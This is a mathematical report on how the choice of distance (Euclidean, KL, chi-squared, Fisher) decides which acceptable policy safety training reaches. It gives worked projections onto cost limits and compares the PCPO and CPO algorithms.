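# How the choice of distance decides which safe policy training reaches

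## What a correction is and how distance between policies is measured

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation or, for a language model, of each reply to a prompt. Developers correct a model by training it until its policy meets some requirement, for example a limit on how often it gives dangerous instructions. Many policies usually meet the same requirement, and training tends to end at one close to the starting policy. "Close" has several mathematical definitions, and they can favour different policies. The choice of definition can therefore affect behaviour that the requirement doesn't cover, such as how often the model refuses a harmless question.

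OpenAI's announcement of *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks ChatGPT how much energy it takes to set off a firework display. The user might be planning a holiday show or building explosives. The paper argues that a choice between complying and refusing is too coarse for such prompts, because a model can answer some of them safely in general terms. Here, a refusal and an outline of how igniters work would both be safe. Safe replies can also differ in tone. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prints a blunt and a warm reply to someone panicking about a presentation, and limits on dangerous content don't distinguish between them.

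Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model starts out giving detailed figures in 50% of its replies to the firework prompt, a general explanation in 40% and a refusal in 10%. The developers allow detailed figures in at most 10%. A model could meet this limit by explaining 80% of the time and refusing 10%, by explaining 60% and refusing 30%, or by explaining 90% and never refusing. The limit doesn't determine the split between explaining and refusing.

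### Reward, cost and the acceptable set

The standard formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical scores for its actions. A policy π assigns a probability π(a | s) to each action a in each situation, or state, s. The reward scores how well an action serves the task, and a separate cost scores what the developers want to avoid. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write J(π) for the expected total reward and J_C(π) for the expected total cost, with later steps counting for less. The acceptable set contains every policy whose expected cost stays within a limit d:

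{ π : J_C(π) ≤ d }

If there are several costs, each has its own limit. The firework example has a single step. Detailed figures have a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, so J_C is the probability of giving detailed figures. The limit d is 0.1.

Reward can narrow the choice within the acceptable set, but developers rarely trust it to decide alone. The reward in preference training is a learned approximation of what people want, and Lambert lists the failures that result from optimizing it too hard: repeated text, switches of language, and readable mathematics with badly wrong answers. *Supervised Policy Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Vuong, Zhang and Ross, 2018) adds a statistical reason for staying close to the old policy. A large update based on one small batch of new data gives too little weight to the much larger body of data that shaped the old policy. Developers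 therefore pick a reference policy, π_ref, and keep the trained policy near it. For language models, π_ref is usually the model before the current stage of training.

### Four ways a distance enters training

Projection is the most direct. Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020), in *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, first improve the reward without regard to the cost limit. If the result breaks the limit, they replace it with the nearest policy that satisfies it:

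minimize D(π, π_mid) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π_mid is the policy after the reward step and D is the chosen distance. Changing D changes which acceptable policy comes out.

With a penalty, training maximizes expected reward minus β times the distance from the reference, where β, the penalty strength, sets how much extra reward justifies a given distance. According to Lambert, most preference training as of 2026 uses such a penalty. This method has no hard limit, and safety enters only through the reward, so nothing guarantees that the final policy lies in the acceptable set.

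A trust region limits how far each update can move the policy. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which gave the approach its name in reinforcement learning, maximizes estimated reward while keeping the new policy within a distance δ of the most recent one. The most recent policy changes after every update, so many short steps can end far from the original model. A penalty on distance from a fixed reference pulls the policy toward the same point throughout training. Some methods use both. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026), for example, combines a divergence from the policy that generated the latest samples with a divergence from the reference.

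The last way needs no explicit distance, because the optimizer supplies one. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, proved this for linear models with more weights than data points, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. For example, if the only data point has inputs (1, 2) and target 1, every pair of weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fits it exactly. Ordinary gradient descent from (1, 1) ends at (0.6, 0.2), the solution nearest the starting point in Euclidean distance. Mirror descent, a variant that measures each step by some other divergence, ends at (0.5, 0.25) from the same starting point when that divergence comes from entropy. The theorem does not extend to neural networks in general, but it shows that training can depend on a distance even when the objective doesn't include one.

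### The distances themselves

Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences. It can compare two policies' parameters (their network weights) or their probabilities. These are separate distances because a network turns weights into probabilities in a complicated way.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, works with ratios of probabilities:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [ p(y) / q(y) ]

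It is zero only when p and q agree. Because the average runs over p, swapping the two arguments changes the value, so KL is not a distance in the strict sense, although practitioners often call it one. The two orders have separate names:

- Reverse KL is KL(π ‖ π_ref), an average over the trained policy's own outputs. It grows when the trained policy often gives replies that the reference rarely gives.
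- Forward KL is KL(π_ref ‖ π), an average over the reference policy's outputs. It grows when the trained policy drops replies that the reference often gives.

Two wider families contain KL. An f-divergence has the form Σ π_ref(y) f(π(y)/π_ref(y)), where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Setting f(t) = t log t gives reverse KL, f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence, Σ (π − π_ref)²/π_ref. A Bregman divergence starts instead from a strictly convex function φ and measures the gap at x between φ and its tangent at y:

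D_φ(x, y) = φ(x) − φ(y) − ∇φ(y)·(x − y)

The function Σ x² yields squared Euclidean distance, and Σ x log x yields KL(x ‖ y) when x and y are probability distributions.

Applied to the firework example, these measures disagree about which policy is closer to the starting model.

| Figures / explanation / refusal | Euclidean (probabilities) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
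| 10% / 80% / 10% | 0.566 | 0.394 | 0.527 | 0.720 |
| 10% / 60% / 30% | 0.490 | 0.412 | 0.533 | 0.820 |
| 10% / 90% / 0% | 0.648 | 0.569 | infinite | 1.045 |

Of the three models, the one that refuses 30% of the time is nearest under Euclidean distance, while the one that keeps refusals at 10% is nearest under the other three distances. Tripling the probability of a rare reply is a modest change in absolute terms but a large one as a ratio. Forward KL rules out the model that never refuses, because the starting model sometimes did. The nearest acceptable policy overall may be none of these three, and it has a closed form under several of the distances.

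Euclidean distance also depends on how finely one lists the replies. If the general explanation comes in ten equally likely wordings and each counts as a separate reply, the first two distances in the Euclidean column become 0.420 and 0.452, and their order reverses. KL and chi-squared do not change, because the ratio between the two policies' probabilities is the same for each wording as it was for the single reply. Language models can word one answer in an enormous number of ways, so this is a serious weakness of Euclidean distance on their output probabilities.

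The Fisher metric is a local distance with the same stability. For a small change u in the probabilities p, its squared length is Σ u²/p, so the same change is longer where the probability is small. Moving a yes-or-no probability from 1% to 2% has about 25 times the squared Fisher length of moving it from 50% to 51%. Müller and Montúfar (2022), in *Geometry and convergence of natural policy gradient methods*, cite Chentsov's theorem that the Fisher metric is, up to a constant factor, the only metric that stays the same whenever one splits outcomes into finer ones in fixed proportions.

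When a policy acts in many states, these measures give a separate distance for each state, and those distances must be averaged. The Kakade divergence is the KL between two policies' action probabilities, averaged over the states that the first policy visits. It is named after Kakade, who proposed weighting the Fisher metric by state frequencies.

### Small steps and large ones

On the parameters θ of a policy, the Fisher metric takes the form of a matrix,

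F = E[ ∇log π_θ (∇log π_θ)ᵀ ]

where the expectation is over the policy's own outputs. A small parameter change v has squared length vᵀFv. A Taylor expansion connects this to KL:

KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ+v) = −E[∇log π_θ]ᵀv − ½ vᵀE[∇²log π_θ]v + third-order terms

The first term vanishes, because E[∇log π_θ] is the gradient of the total probability, which always equals 1. In the second, −E[∇²log π_θ] is another expression for F. That leaves

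KL(π_θ ‖ π_θ+v) ≈ ½ vᵀFv

*New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) points out that swapping the two policies in the KL divergence leaves the second-order term unchanged, so forward and reverse KL nearly agree for small changes. Müller and Montúfar show that the same is true of any smooth Bregman divergence when its arguments are swapped.

The agreement fades with distance. Take a reference policy that refuses some request 10% of the time:

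| Trained policy refuses | Reverse KL | Forward KL | ½ vᵀFv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.00054 | 0.00052 | 0.00056 |
| 60% | 0.751 | 0.551 | 1.389 |
| 100% | 2.303 | infinite | 4.500 |

At 11%, forward KL, reverse KL and the Fisher approximation are within about 6% of one another. At 60%, the Fisher approximation is nearly twice the reverse KL, and at 100%, forward KL is infinite while reverse KL is still moderate.

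*CPGD* (2025), which describes a training method that limits each policy update, reports that the two directions often give similar results in practice because probability ratios between successive policies usually stay near 1. That reasoning fits trust regions well, but it applies less well to a penalty toward the original model, because the trained policy may be far from that model by the end of a run.

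### Rescaling a parameter

Suppose a policy refuses with probability σ(θ) = 1/(1 + e^−θ). Moving θ from 0 to 1 raises the refusal rate from 50% to 73% and covers a Euclidean distance of 1. If a programmer stores φ = 10θ instead, the same change in behaviour covers a distance of 10. The reverse KL is 0.111 in both cases.

The choice of units also changes what training does. The gradient with respect to φ is a tenth of the gradient with respect to θ, and a step in φ moves θ a tenth as far. At the same learning rate, gradient ascent on φ therefore changes θ by only a hundredth as much. Achiam and colleagues note that the ordinary policy gradient results from limiting Euclidean distance on parameters, so it also depends on the units.

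The Fisher length of a step does not depend on the coordinates used for the parameters. *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2026) gives a short proof. Under a change of coordinates with Jacobian A, the Fisher matrix F becomes A⁻ᵀFA⁻¹, which cancels the stretching of the step. The natural gradient, F⁻¹∇J(θ), therefore points in the same direction in policy space under any parameterization. For small steps, this direction gains the most reward per unit of KL.

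The same parameter change can also have different effects within a single parameterization. *First-order and second-order variants of the gradient descent in a unified framework* (2018) illustrates this with a bell-shaped distribution whose mean shifts by a fixed amount. A shift of 1 gives a KL divergence of 0.5 when the standard deviation is 1, and 50 when it is 0.1.

### Which KL a paper means

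This report uses the names above for the same formulas throughout, even when a cited work names them differently. Several recent papers use the names the same way, including *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) and *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026), which uses "forward" when the fixed distribution comes first. Vuong and colleagues do the opposite, calling a limit on KL(new ‖ old) "forward" and a limit on KL(old ‖ new) "backward". Their formula for the backward limit repeats the forward one, apparently by misprint.

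Papers also differ in which distribution they hold fixed. In *Greedification Operators for Policy Optimization* (2021), it is a target built from estimates of how good each action is, so "reverse KL" measures distance from a goal rather than from a starting point. Lambert's chapter on regularization uses both senses. Lambert calls the penalty toward the reference model a reverse KL, and later writes that supervised fine-tuning minimizes forward KL and reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL, both relative to the policy that training aims at.

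Trust-region papers differ on which policy comes first in the KL divergence. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* puts the old policy first, while Achiam and colleagues, and later Yang and colleagues, put the new one first. The theoretical guarantee that an update will not reduce reward holds in either order, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) explains. The guarantee depends on total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, and by Pinsker's inequality total variation is at most √(KL/2) in either direction. The order does matter for a penalty toward a reference policy, because each direction has its own optimal policy, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) sets out.

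## Projecting a distribution onto a safety limit, with numbers

With a single prompt and a short list of possible replies, one can find the nearest acceptable policy by hand. Let q(y) be the base model's probability of giving reply y, and let c(y) be the cost of that reply. The projection is the distribution p that solves

minimize D(p, q) subject to Σ p(y) c(y) ≤ h and Σ p(y) = 1

where h is the limit and no probability may be negative. If q already meets the limit, it is its own projection. If every reply costs more than h, no distribution meets the limit. In all other cases the solution has an expected cost of exactly h, because a distribution with cost to spare could move a little closer to q. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* (2026), which applies the reverse-KL version to radios that change channels to evade a jammer, proves that this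 solution is unique.

### One calculation, three formulas

The method of Lagrange multipliers adds the constraints to the objective, each with its own unknown multiplier:

L = D(p, q) + λ(Σ p(y) c(y) − h) + μ(Σ p(y) − 1)

At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each positive p(y) is zero. With reverse KL, D is Σ p log(p/q), and the condition reads log(p/q) + 1 + λc + μ = 0. Solving for p gives

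p = q·exp(−λc) / Z, with Z = Σ q·exp(−λc)

With forward KL, D is Σ q log(q/p), and the condition −q/p + λc + μ = 0 gives

p = q / (μ + λc)

For Euclidean distance it is easier to minimize half the squared distance, which has the same solution. The condition is p − q + λc + μ = 0. Writing k for −μ, and setting any probability that would come out negative to zero, gives

p = max(0, q − λc + k)

In each formula, λ sets how strongly cost is penalized. Raising it lowers the expected cost, so a simple numerical search finds the value that meets the limit. The forward-KL formula also contains μ, but multiplying its condition by p and summing over replies gives μ = 1 − λh, so λ is the only unknown to search for.

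These formulas also appear outside projection. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, and *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derive the forward-KL form for training that maximizes a reward R minus a penalty. Their result, βq/(Λ − R) with Λ a constant, is the formula above with −c as the reward. Statisticians use the same mathematics to reweight data points to match known averages. They call the forward-KL method empirical likelihood and the reverse-KL method exponential tilting (*Cressie Read Power Divergence for Moment-Based Estimation*, 2026).

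A language model has too many possible replies for anyone to compute Z exactly. *Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses the exponential formula as a training target. Its algorithm gives each reply a reward of −λc and adjusts λ during training. With several limits, each cost has its own λ, and the exponent contains the sum of the costs weighted by their λs.

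### Safe, borderline and severe replies

Suppose a model gives safe replies 70% of the time, borderline replies 20% and severe replies 10%, and these replies have costs of 0, 1 and 10 respectively. The expected cost is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.2, which is above the limit of 0.3.

For reverse KL, the search gives λ ≈ 0.229. The three weights are then 0.7, 0.2·exp(−0.229) ≈ 0.159 and 0.1·exp(−2.29) ≈ 0.010. Dividing them by their sum, 0.869, gives the probabilities. For forward KL, λ ≈ 0.557 and μ ≈ 0.833. For Euclidean distance, λ ≈ 0.0148 and k ≈ 0.0544, and no probability needs clipping. The table also includes the chi-squared divergence, whose solution has the form q(1 + k − λc) when nothing needs clipping.

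| Distance | Safe | Borderline | Severe | A reply gains probability if its cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.754 | 0.240 | 0.006 | 3.67 |
| Chi-squared | 0.786 | 0.204 | 0.010 | 1.20 |
| Reverse KL | 0.805 | 0.183 | 0.012 | 0.61 |
| Forward KL | 0.841 | 0.144 | 0.016 | 0.30 |

All four policies have an expected cost of 0.3, but in a thousand replies the Euclidean policy gives about 6 severe and 240 borderline ones, while the forward-KL policy gives about 16 severe and 144 borderline ones. When the limit holds exactly, the severe rate t determines the other two rates. The borderline rate must be 0.3 − 10t and the safe rate 0.7 + 9t, so the choice of distance in effect determines the whole distribution by setting t.

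Euclidean distance gives the lowest severe rate because it depends only on how much probability moves. Taking one percentage point from the severe replies lowers the expected cost ten times as much as taking it from the borderline ones, so nearly all of the reduction comes from the severe replies. The two KL divergences depend on ratios, so they heavily penalise the Euclidean solution's more than sixteenfold cut in the severe rate. Forward KL gives the smallest cut because it grows without bound as any reply's probability approaches zero.

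The last column explains the borderline rates. Euclidean projection raises the probability of every reply whose cost is below the unweighted average of the three costs, 3.67, so borderline replies become more common than in the base model. Under chi-squared, the threshold is the base model's expected cost, 1.2. Under forward KL, it is the limit h, because the formula simplifies to q/(1 + λ(c − h)).

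Which policy is safest depends on whether the costs assigned to replies match the harm they do. If a severe reply does 30 times the harm of a borderline one, the true expected costs are 0.42 for Euclidean distance, 0.53 for reverse KL and 0.61 for forward KL. If it does only 5 times the harm, the order reverses, and the costs are 0.27 for Euclidean distance, 0.24 for reverse KL and 0.22 for forward KL. Developers who specifically want a low rate of severe replies can set a separate limit on that rate instead of relying on the choice of distance.

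At a tighter limit of h = 0.2, the Euclidean solution gives 80% safe replies, 20% borderline and no severe ones. Both KL formulas multiply q by a positive number, so severe replies stay possible at every limit above zero.

Projection can also change behaviour that the cost doesn't measure. *Model-Adaptive and Risk-Constrained Frequency Hopping Against Predictive Jammers* uses Pinsker's inequality to bound such changes. If a score lies between 0 and 1, its average can change by at most √(KL(p ‖ q)/2). In the example the reverse KL is 0.071, so the average of any such score can change by at most 0.19.

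### A limit on one class of replies

Many safety requirements concern a yes-or-no property, such as whether a reply contains dangerous instructions. Let B be the class of replies with the property and A the class without it. The limit requires p(B) ≤ h, and the base model q breaks it, since q(B) > h. In this case, KL divergence in either direction, chi-squared and every other f-divergence with a strictly convex f give the same projection.

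The proof uses the data-processing inequality, by which merging outcomes into classes never increases an f-divergence. Jensen's inequality, which puts the average of a convex function at or above the function of the average, gives for class B

Σ q(y) f(p(y)/q(y)) ≥ q(B) f(p(B)/q(B)), summing over y in B

The same holds for A, and adding the two lines gives

D_f(p ‖ q) ≥ q(A) f(p(A)/q(A)) + q(B) f(p(B)/q(B))

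For a strictly convex f, the two sides are equal only if p(y)/q(y) is constant within each class. The nearest policy must therefore rescale the base probabilities by one factor in A and another in B. That leaves p(B) to choose. The right-hand side is zero at p(B) = q(B) and grows as p(B) falls, so the best choice is p(B) = h. The projection is

p(y) = q(y)·h/q(B) in B, and p(y) = q(y)·(1 − h)/q(A) in A

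The solution is the same for every strictly convex f. Total variation comes from f(t) = |t − 1|/2, which is convex but not strictly convex, and it has many equally near solutions. These include any policy that takes the excess probability out of B and only adds to replies in A.

The firework example has a limit of this kind, which cuts replies with detailed figures from 50% to 10%. Rescaling raises explanations from 40% to 72% and refusals from 10% to 18%. Euclidean distance adds 20 percentage points to each, giving 60% explanations and 30% refusals. Refusals therefore become 1.8 times as common under rescaling and three times as common under Euclidean distance.

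### A complete ban

The gap widens when the limit is zero. Take four replies with base probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02, and forbid the first.

| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| KL projection | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Euclidean projection | 0 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

KL projection divides the three remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.40. Euclidean projection instead adds 0.20 to each, a third of the removed 0.60. This raises the probability of one reply from 2% to 22%, regardless of its quality. The result gets worse with more replies. If the list also held 997 nonsensical replies with base probabilities near zero, each permitted reply would gain 0.0006, and nonsense would make up about 60% of the output.

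The KL projection onto a complete ban is the base model's distribution with the forbidden replies filtered out. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this leaves the relative frequencies of permitted replies unchanged. If the base model gave one permitted reply four times as often as another, the filtered model does too. Sampling from the base model and discarding forbidden replies produces exactly this distribution, but it is slow when most samples are forbidden.

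Filtering each token as the model writes is faster than filtering whole replies, but it generally gives a different result. Constrained decoding blocks tokens that would break a required format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. According to *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), each step is a reverse-KL projection of the next-token probabilities, at a distance of −log Z, where Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens before rescaling. Suppose a model starts half its replies with word A and half with word B, and that 10% of continuations are acceptable after A and 90% after B. If whole replies are filtered, 10% of those that remain start with A, whereas if bad tokens are blocked only as they come up later in the reply, half still start with A.

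At a limit of exactly zero, forward KL needs separate treatment. Every policy that obeys the ban drops a reply that the base model gives, so all of them are infinitely far from the base and there is no nearest one. The remedy is to allow the forbidden reply a small probability ε and then shrink it. For each ε the nearest policy is

(ε, 0.75(1 − ε), 0.20(1 − ε), 0.05(1 − ε))

As ε shrinks from 0.001 to 0.000001, the forward KL rises from 3.5 to 7.6, and it grows without bound as ε approaches 0. The policy still converges to (0, 0.75, 0.20, 0.05), the same policy that reverse KL gives directly.

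### What the Pythagorean inequality guarantees

Csiszar (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, studied reverse-KL projection onto convex sets, meaning sets that contain every mixture of their members. A limit on expected cost defines such a set, because mixing two distributions mixes their expected costs in the same proportion. Csiszar proved that a member p* of a convex set, at a finite KL from q, is the projection of q exactly when every other member p satisfies

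KL(p ‖ q) ≥ KL(p ‖ p*) + KL(p* ‖ q)

KL plays the role that squared length plays in Pythagoras' theorem. In the firework example, let p be the Euclidean solution with 30% refusals and p* the KL projection with 18%. The KL of p from the base is 0.412, which equals the KL of p from p* (0.044) plus the KL of p* from the base (0.368). Equality holds whenever p meets the limit exactly. A policy that never gives figures, explains 80% of the time and refuses 20% goes beyond what the limit requires. Its KL from the base is 0.693, which is greater than the corresponding sum of 0.473.

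Rearranging the inequality shows that, for every acceptable policy p, projecting the base model reduces KL(p ‖ model) by at least KL(p* ‖ q), which is 0.368 in this example. This includes any policy the developers would have preferred on reflection, even though they may not know which one that is. It doesn't make p* the best acceptable policy, since KL doesn't measure how useful replies are.

If an acceptable policy's KL from the base is within 0.01 of the minimum, its KL from p* is at most 0.01. More generally, a sequence of acceptable distributions whose KL from the base approaches the minimum must converge to p*, which *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) describes as the inequality's main use. As a further consequence, Csiszar notes that the projection gives a reply zero probability only if every acceptable policy at a finite KL from the base does too.

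Swapping the arguments throughout breaks the inequality. In the firework example the forward KL from the base to the policy with 30% refusals is 0.533. The two parts, through the projection, are 0.511 and 0.039, which add up to more than 0.533. *Reverse Information Projections and Optimal E-statistics* (2023) gives the condition that holds for forward KL on a convex set. If p̂ is the forward-KL projection, every acceptable p satisfies

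Σ p(y) q(y)/p̂(y) ≤ 1

For a limit on expected cost, the formula for p̂ turns the left side into 1 + λ(Σ p(y) c(y) − h), which is at most 1 because p meets the limit. Jensen's inequality then gives KL(p ‖ p̂) ≤ KL(p ‖ q). By this measure, forward-KL projection doesn't move the model away from any acceptable policy, but the condition alone does not guarantee that the model gets closer by as much as the distance it moved.

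### When the model cannot represent the nearest policy

So far p could be any distribution. A real model can produce only the distributions that its architecture and parameters allow, and these rarely form a convex set. If the rescaled policy isn't among them, minimizing KL in one direction can give a very different substitute from minimizing it in the other.

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) explains how the two directions of KL divergence differ when training fits a model to a fixed target, here the filtered distribution. Researchers call KL(model ‖ target) mode-seeking because minimizing it tends to make a limited model settle on a few of the target's peaks, or modes, and leave out other good replies. They call KL(target ‖ model) mass-covering because minimizing it makes a limited model spread over the whole target, as well as some unacceptable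 replies.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives an example small enough to calculate exactly. A reply consists of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and it is valid if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible replies are valid, and the base model gives a valid one about 35% of the time. The trained model's choice of last token depends only on the middle one. It can't give both (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1) without sometimes giving the invalid (0, 1, 1), so it can't match the filtered distribution.

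The mass-covering fit produced valid replies only about 39% of the time. The mode-seeking fit needed a softened target, because KL(model ‖ target) is infinite for any model that ever gives an invalid reply. Dymetman maximized the rate of valid replies minus β times the reverse KL from the base model, which amounts to fitting a target where invalid replies keep a little probability. At β = 0.2, the model put 97% of its probability on (0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 1) and (2, 2, 2), which it can produce by repeating the previous token. The other six valid replies, which make up about 49% of the filtered distribution, almost disappeared. At β = 0.1, the model gave (0, 0, 0) 97% of the time.

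The mass-covering model fails as a safety correction because about 61% of its replies are still invalid. The mode-seeking model satisfies the rule but loses most of the acceptable behaviour that projection should have preserved. Limited capacity only partly explains this loss. When Dymetman gave the model enough flexibility to represent the filtered distribution, gradient ascent from the base model still collapsed at small β. Starting from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

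GX-Chen and colleagues show that the effect of the KL direction depends on the model family. They fitted a two-peaked target with a single bell curve and with a model that has a free probability for every outcome. The bell curve settled on one peak under KL(model ‖ target) and stretched across both under KL(target ‖ model), while the flexible model recovered both peaks either way. They also warn against applying the labels "mode-seeking" and "mass-covering" to penalties that keep a model near its reference policy. Training with a forward-KL penalty does not in general follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target, so it need not be mass-covering. Under either penalty, if two replies earn the same reward and both have nonzero probability under the reference policy, the optimal policy keeps the ratio of their reference probabilities.

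## Correcting the parameters: Euclidean or Fisher distance

The projections in the previous section changed probabilities directly. A neural network's probabilities all depend on shared parameters θ, so developers correct a neural network policy by changing θ, and one change can alter behaviour in every state. They can measure the size of that change with Euclidean distance on θ or with the Fisher metric.

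Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO), an algorithm by Yang and colleagues, has one version for Euclidean distance and one for Fisher distance, and the two differ only in a single matrix. PCPO is a constrained reinforcement learning method, so its cost limit applies to the average over many runs. *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection* (2025) points out that such methods typically don't ensure that each individual run is safe.

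### One PCPO update

Each update starts by running the current policy π_k, with parameters θ_k, and recording its states, actions, rewards and costs. From this record the algorithm estimates four quantities:

- g, the gradient of expected reward
- a, the gradient of expected cost
- b = J_C(π_k) − d, the amount by which the policy exceeds the limit d (negative if it is within the limit)
- H, the Fisher matrix averaged over the states that π_k visits (written F earlier)

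The estimates are reliable only for small changes. The exact change in expected cost from π_k to a new policy π is

J_C(π) − J_C(π_k) = E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ)

Here γ is the discount factor for later steps, and A_C(s, a) is the extra cost of taking action a in state s instead of following π_k. The average is over states the new policy visits, but there is no data from that policy yet, so PCPO averages over the old policy's states. This is correct to first order in θ. The paper's projection formula omits the factor 1/(1 − γ), although the proof includes it. At γ = 0.995, the value used in four of the six experiments, this factor is 200, so an implementation without it would get the distance to move badly wrong.

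The reward step maximizes gᵀ(θ − θ_k) while keeping the approximate KL, ½(θ − θ_k)ᵀH(θ − θ_k), at or below δ. The solution is a natural-gradient step:

θ_mid = θ_k + ηH⁻¹g, with η = √(2δ / gᵀH⁻¹g)

The projection then corrects any violation. PCPO replaces the true cost limit, whose boundary may curve, with a flat approximation, and looks for the nearest parameters that satisfy it:

minimize ½(θ − θ_mid)ᵀL(θ − θ_mid) subject to aᵀ(θ − θ_k) + b ≤ 0

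Setting L to the identity matrix I gives Euclidean distance. Setting L = H gives Fisher distance, which Yang and colleagues call KL projection. With a Lagrange multiplier λ, the minimum satisfies L(θ − θ_mid) + λa = 0, so

θ_new = θ_mid − λL⁻¹a, with λ = max(0, [aᵀ(θ_mid − θ_k) + b] / aᵀL⁻¹a)

The expression in square brackets is the violation the algorithm predicts after the reward step. Both versions reduce the predicted cost by this amount, but they move the parameters in different directions.

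### The same violation, corrected twice

A policy with two parameters might have H = diag(100, 1), a cost gradient of (1, 1) and a predicted violation of 1. A small change to the first parameter affects the outputs much more than the same change to the second, producing 100 times as much KL. Both changes have the same effect on cost.

For Euclidean distance, aᵀa = 2, so λ = 0.5 and the correction is (−0.5, −0.5). Its local KL is ½(100 × 0.25 + 0.25) ≈ 12.6. For Fisher distance, H⁻¹a = (0.01, 1) and aᵀH⁻¹a = 1.01, so the correction is about (−0.01, −0.99), with a local KL of 0.50. The Fisher correction barely changes the sensitive parameter and lowers the cost mostly by changing the other one. Its Euclidean length is greater, 0.99 against 0.71, but it changes the outputs far less.

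These numbers only illustrate the geometry, because the quadratic approximation to KL is inaccurate at such sizes. KL grows with the square of the violation, so a violation of 0.01 gives a KL of about 0.00126 for the Euclidean correction and 0.00005 for the Fisher correction, still a ratio of about 25. This cost gradient gives the largest ratio that Kantorovich's inequality allows for this H, (κ + 1)²/4κ, where κ is the condition number of H, the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value. If the cost gradient a pointed along either axis, the two corrections would be identical.

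The correction with the smaller KL can still change some other behaviours more. Suppose the limit doesn't cover behaviours X and Y, and that X's frequency depends only on the first parameter and Y's only on the second. To first order, the Euclidean correction changes X's frequency about 50 times as much as the Fisher correction does, but it changes Y's only half as much.

### CPO applies both limits together

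Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the earlier algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, has no separate projection. It maximizes gᵀ(θ − θ_k) subject to the KL limit and the linearized cost limit at the same time. When both limits bind, the update is

θ_new = θ_k + (1/λ)H⁻¹(g − νa)

where λ and ν are the multipliers for the KL limit and the cost limit. CPO works out both afresh at each update, whereas the usual Lagrangian methods carry ν over and adjust it gradually, so that the policy can break the limit while ν catches up. A fixed ν is also hard to choose. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a penalty coefficient of 1 produced policies with massive costs, and a coefficient of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

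For a policy exactly at its cost limit, CPO and the Fisher version of PCPO move in the same direction along the boundary, but CPO continues to the edge of the trust region and PCPO may stop well short of it. The difference is larger when the policy is far over the limit. An update needs a KL of at least b²/(2aᵀH⁻¹a) to reach the linearized limit, and if this exceeds δ, no update can reach the limit and stay within the trust region. CPO then drops the reward objective and takes the largest step allowed in the direction −H⁻¹a. In the example above, with the δ = 0.0001 that Yang and colleagues use, each recovery step would remove about 0.014 of the violation, so recovery would take about 70 updates.

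Recovery can also restrict what the policy learns. *SB-TRPO* (2025) analyses a two-state problem in which CPO's updates never raise the probability of one action in the first state, because raising it would increase both the cost and the KL divergence.

PCPO always has a solution, but its projection has no limit on size. Removing the whole violation at once would take a KL of about 0.5, nearly 5,000 times δ, and the linear estimate of cost would probably be wrong at that distance. Yang and colleagues' guarantee reflects this. For the Fisher version, the KL between the old and new policies is approximately at most

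δ + b²/(2aᵀH⁻¹a)

where the second term applies only if the old policy broke the limit. If it did not, the projection can't take the policy outside the trust region. The proof uses the Pythagorean inequality from the previous section and the near-symmetry of KL for small steps.

The Euclidean version has no such guarantee. If the policy starts exactly at its safety limit, with H and a as before and g = (0, 1), the reward step moves the second parameter by η. Euclidean projection then returns the policy to the safety limit by subtracting η/2 from both parameters. The complete update is (−η/2, η/2), with a local KL of about 25δ, which exceeds the limit on policy change. The complete Fisher update has a KL of only about 0.01δ, but it collects about a fiftieth as much reward as the Euclidean update, which makes faster progress here by breaking that limit.

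Even the Fisher guarantee is weak in practice. For a policy that starts within its limit, CPO and PCPO share the bound

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy in any state. With γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.0001, the last term is about 563ε. In a task with a cost limit of 5, the bound permits twice that limit once ε reaches 0.009. Any assurance that the limit holds therefore has to come mostly from measurement.

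### Where training stops

Repeated updates end at a policy where the projection exactly undoes the reward step:

ηH⁻¹g = λL⁻¹a

With L = H, this reduces to g = (λ/η)a, so the reward and cost gradients are parallel, which is the usual optimality condition. If they were not parallel, some small move along the boundary would raise the reward without raising the cost. With L = I, training stops where H⁻¹g is parallel to a, and such a move may still exist.

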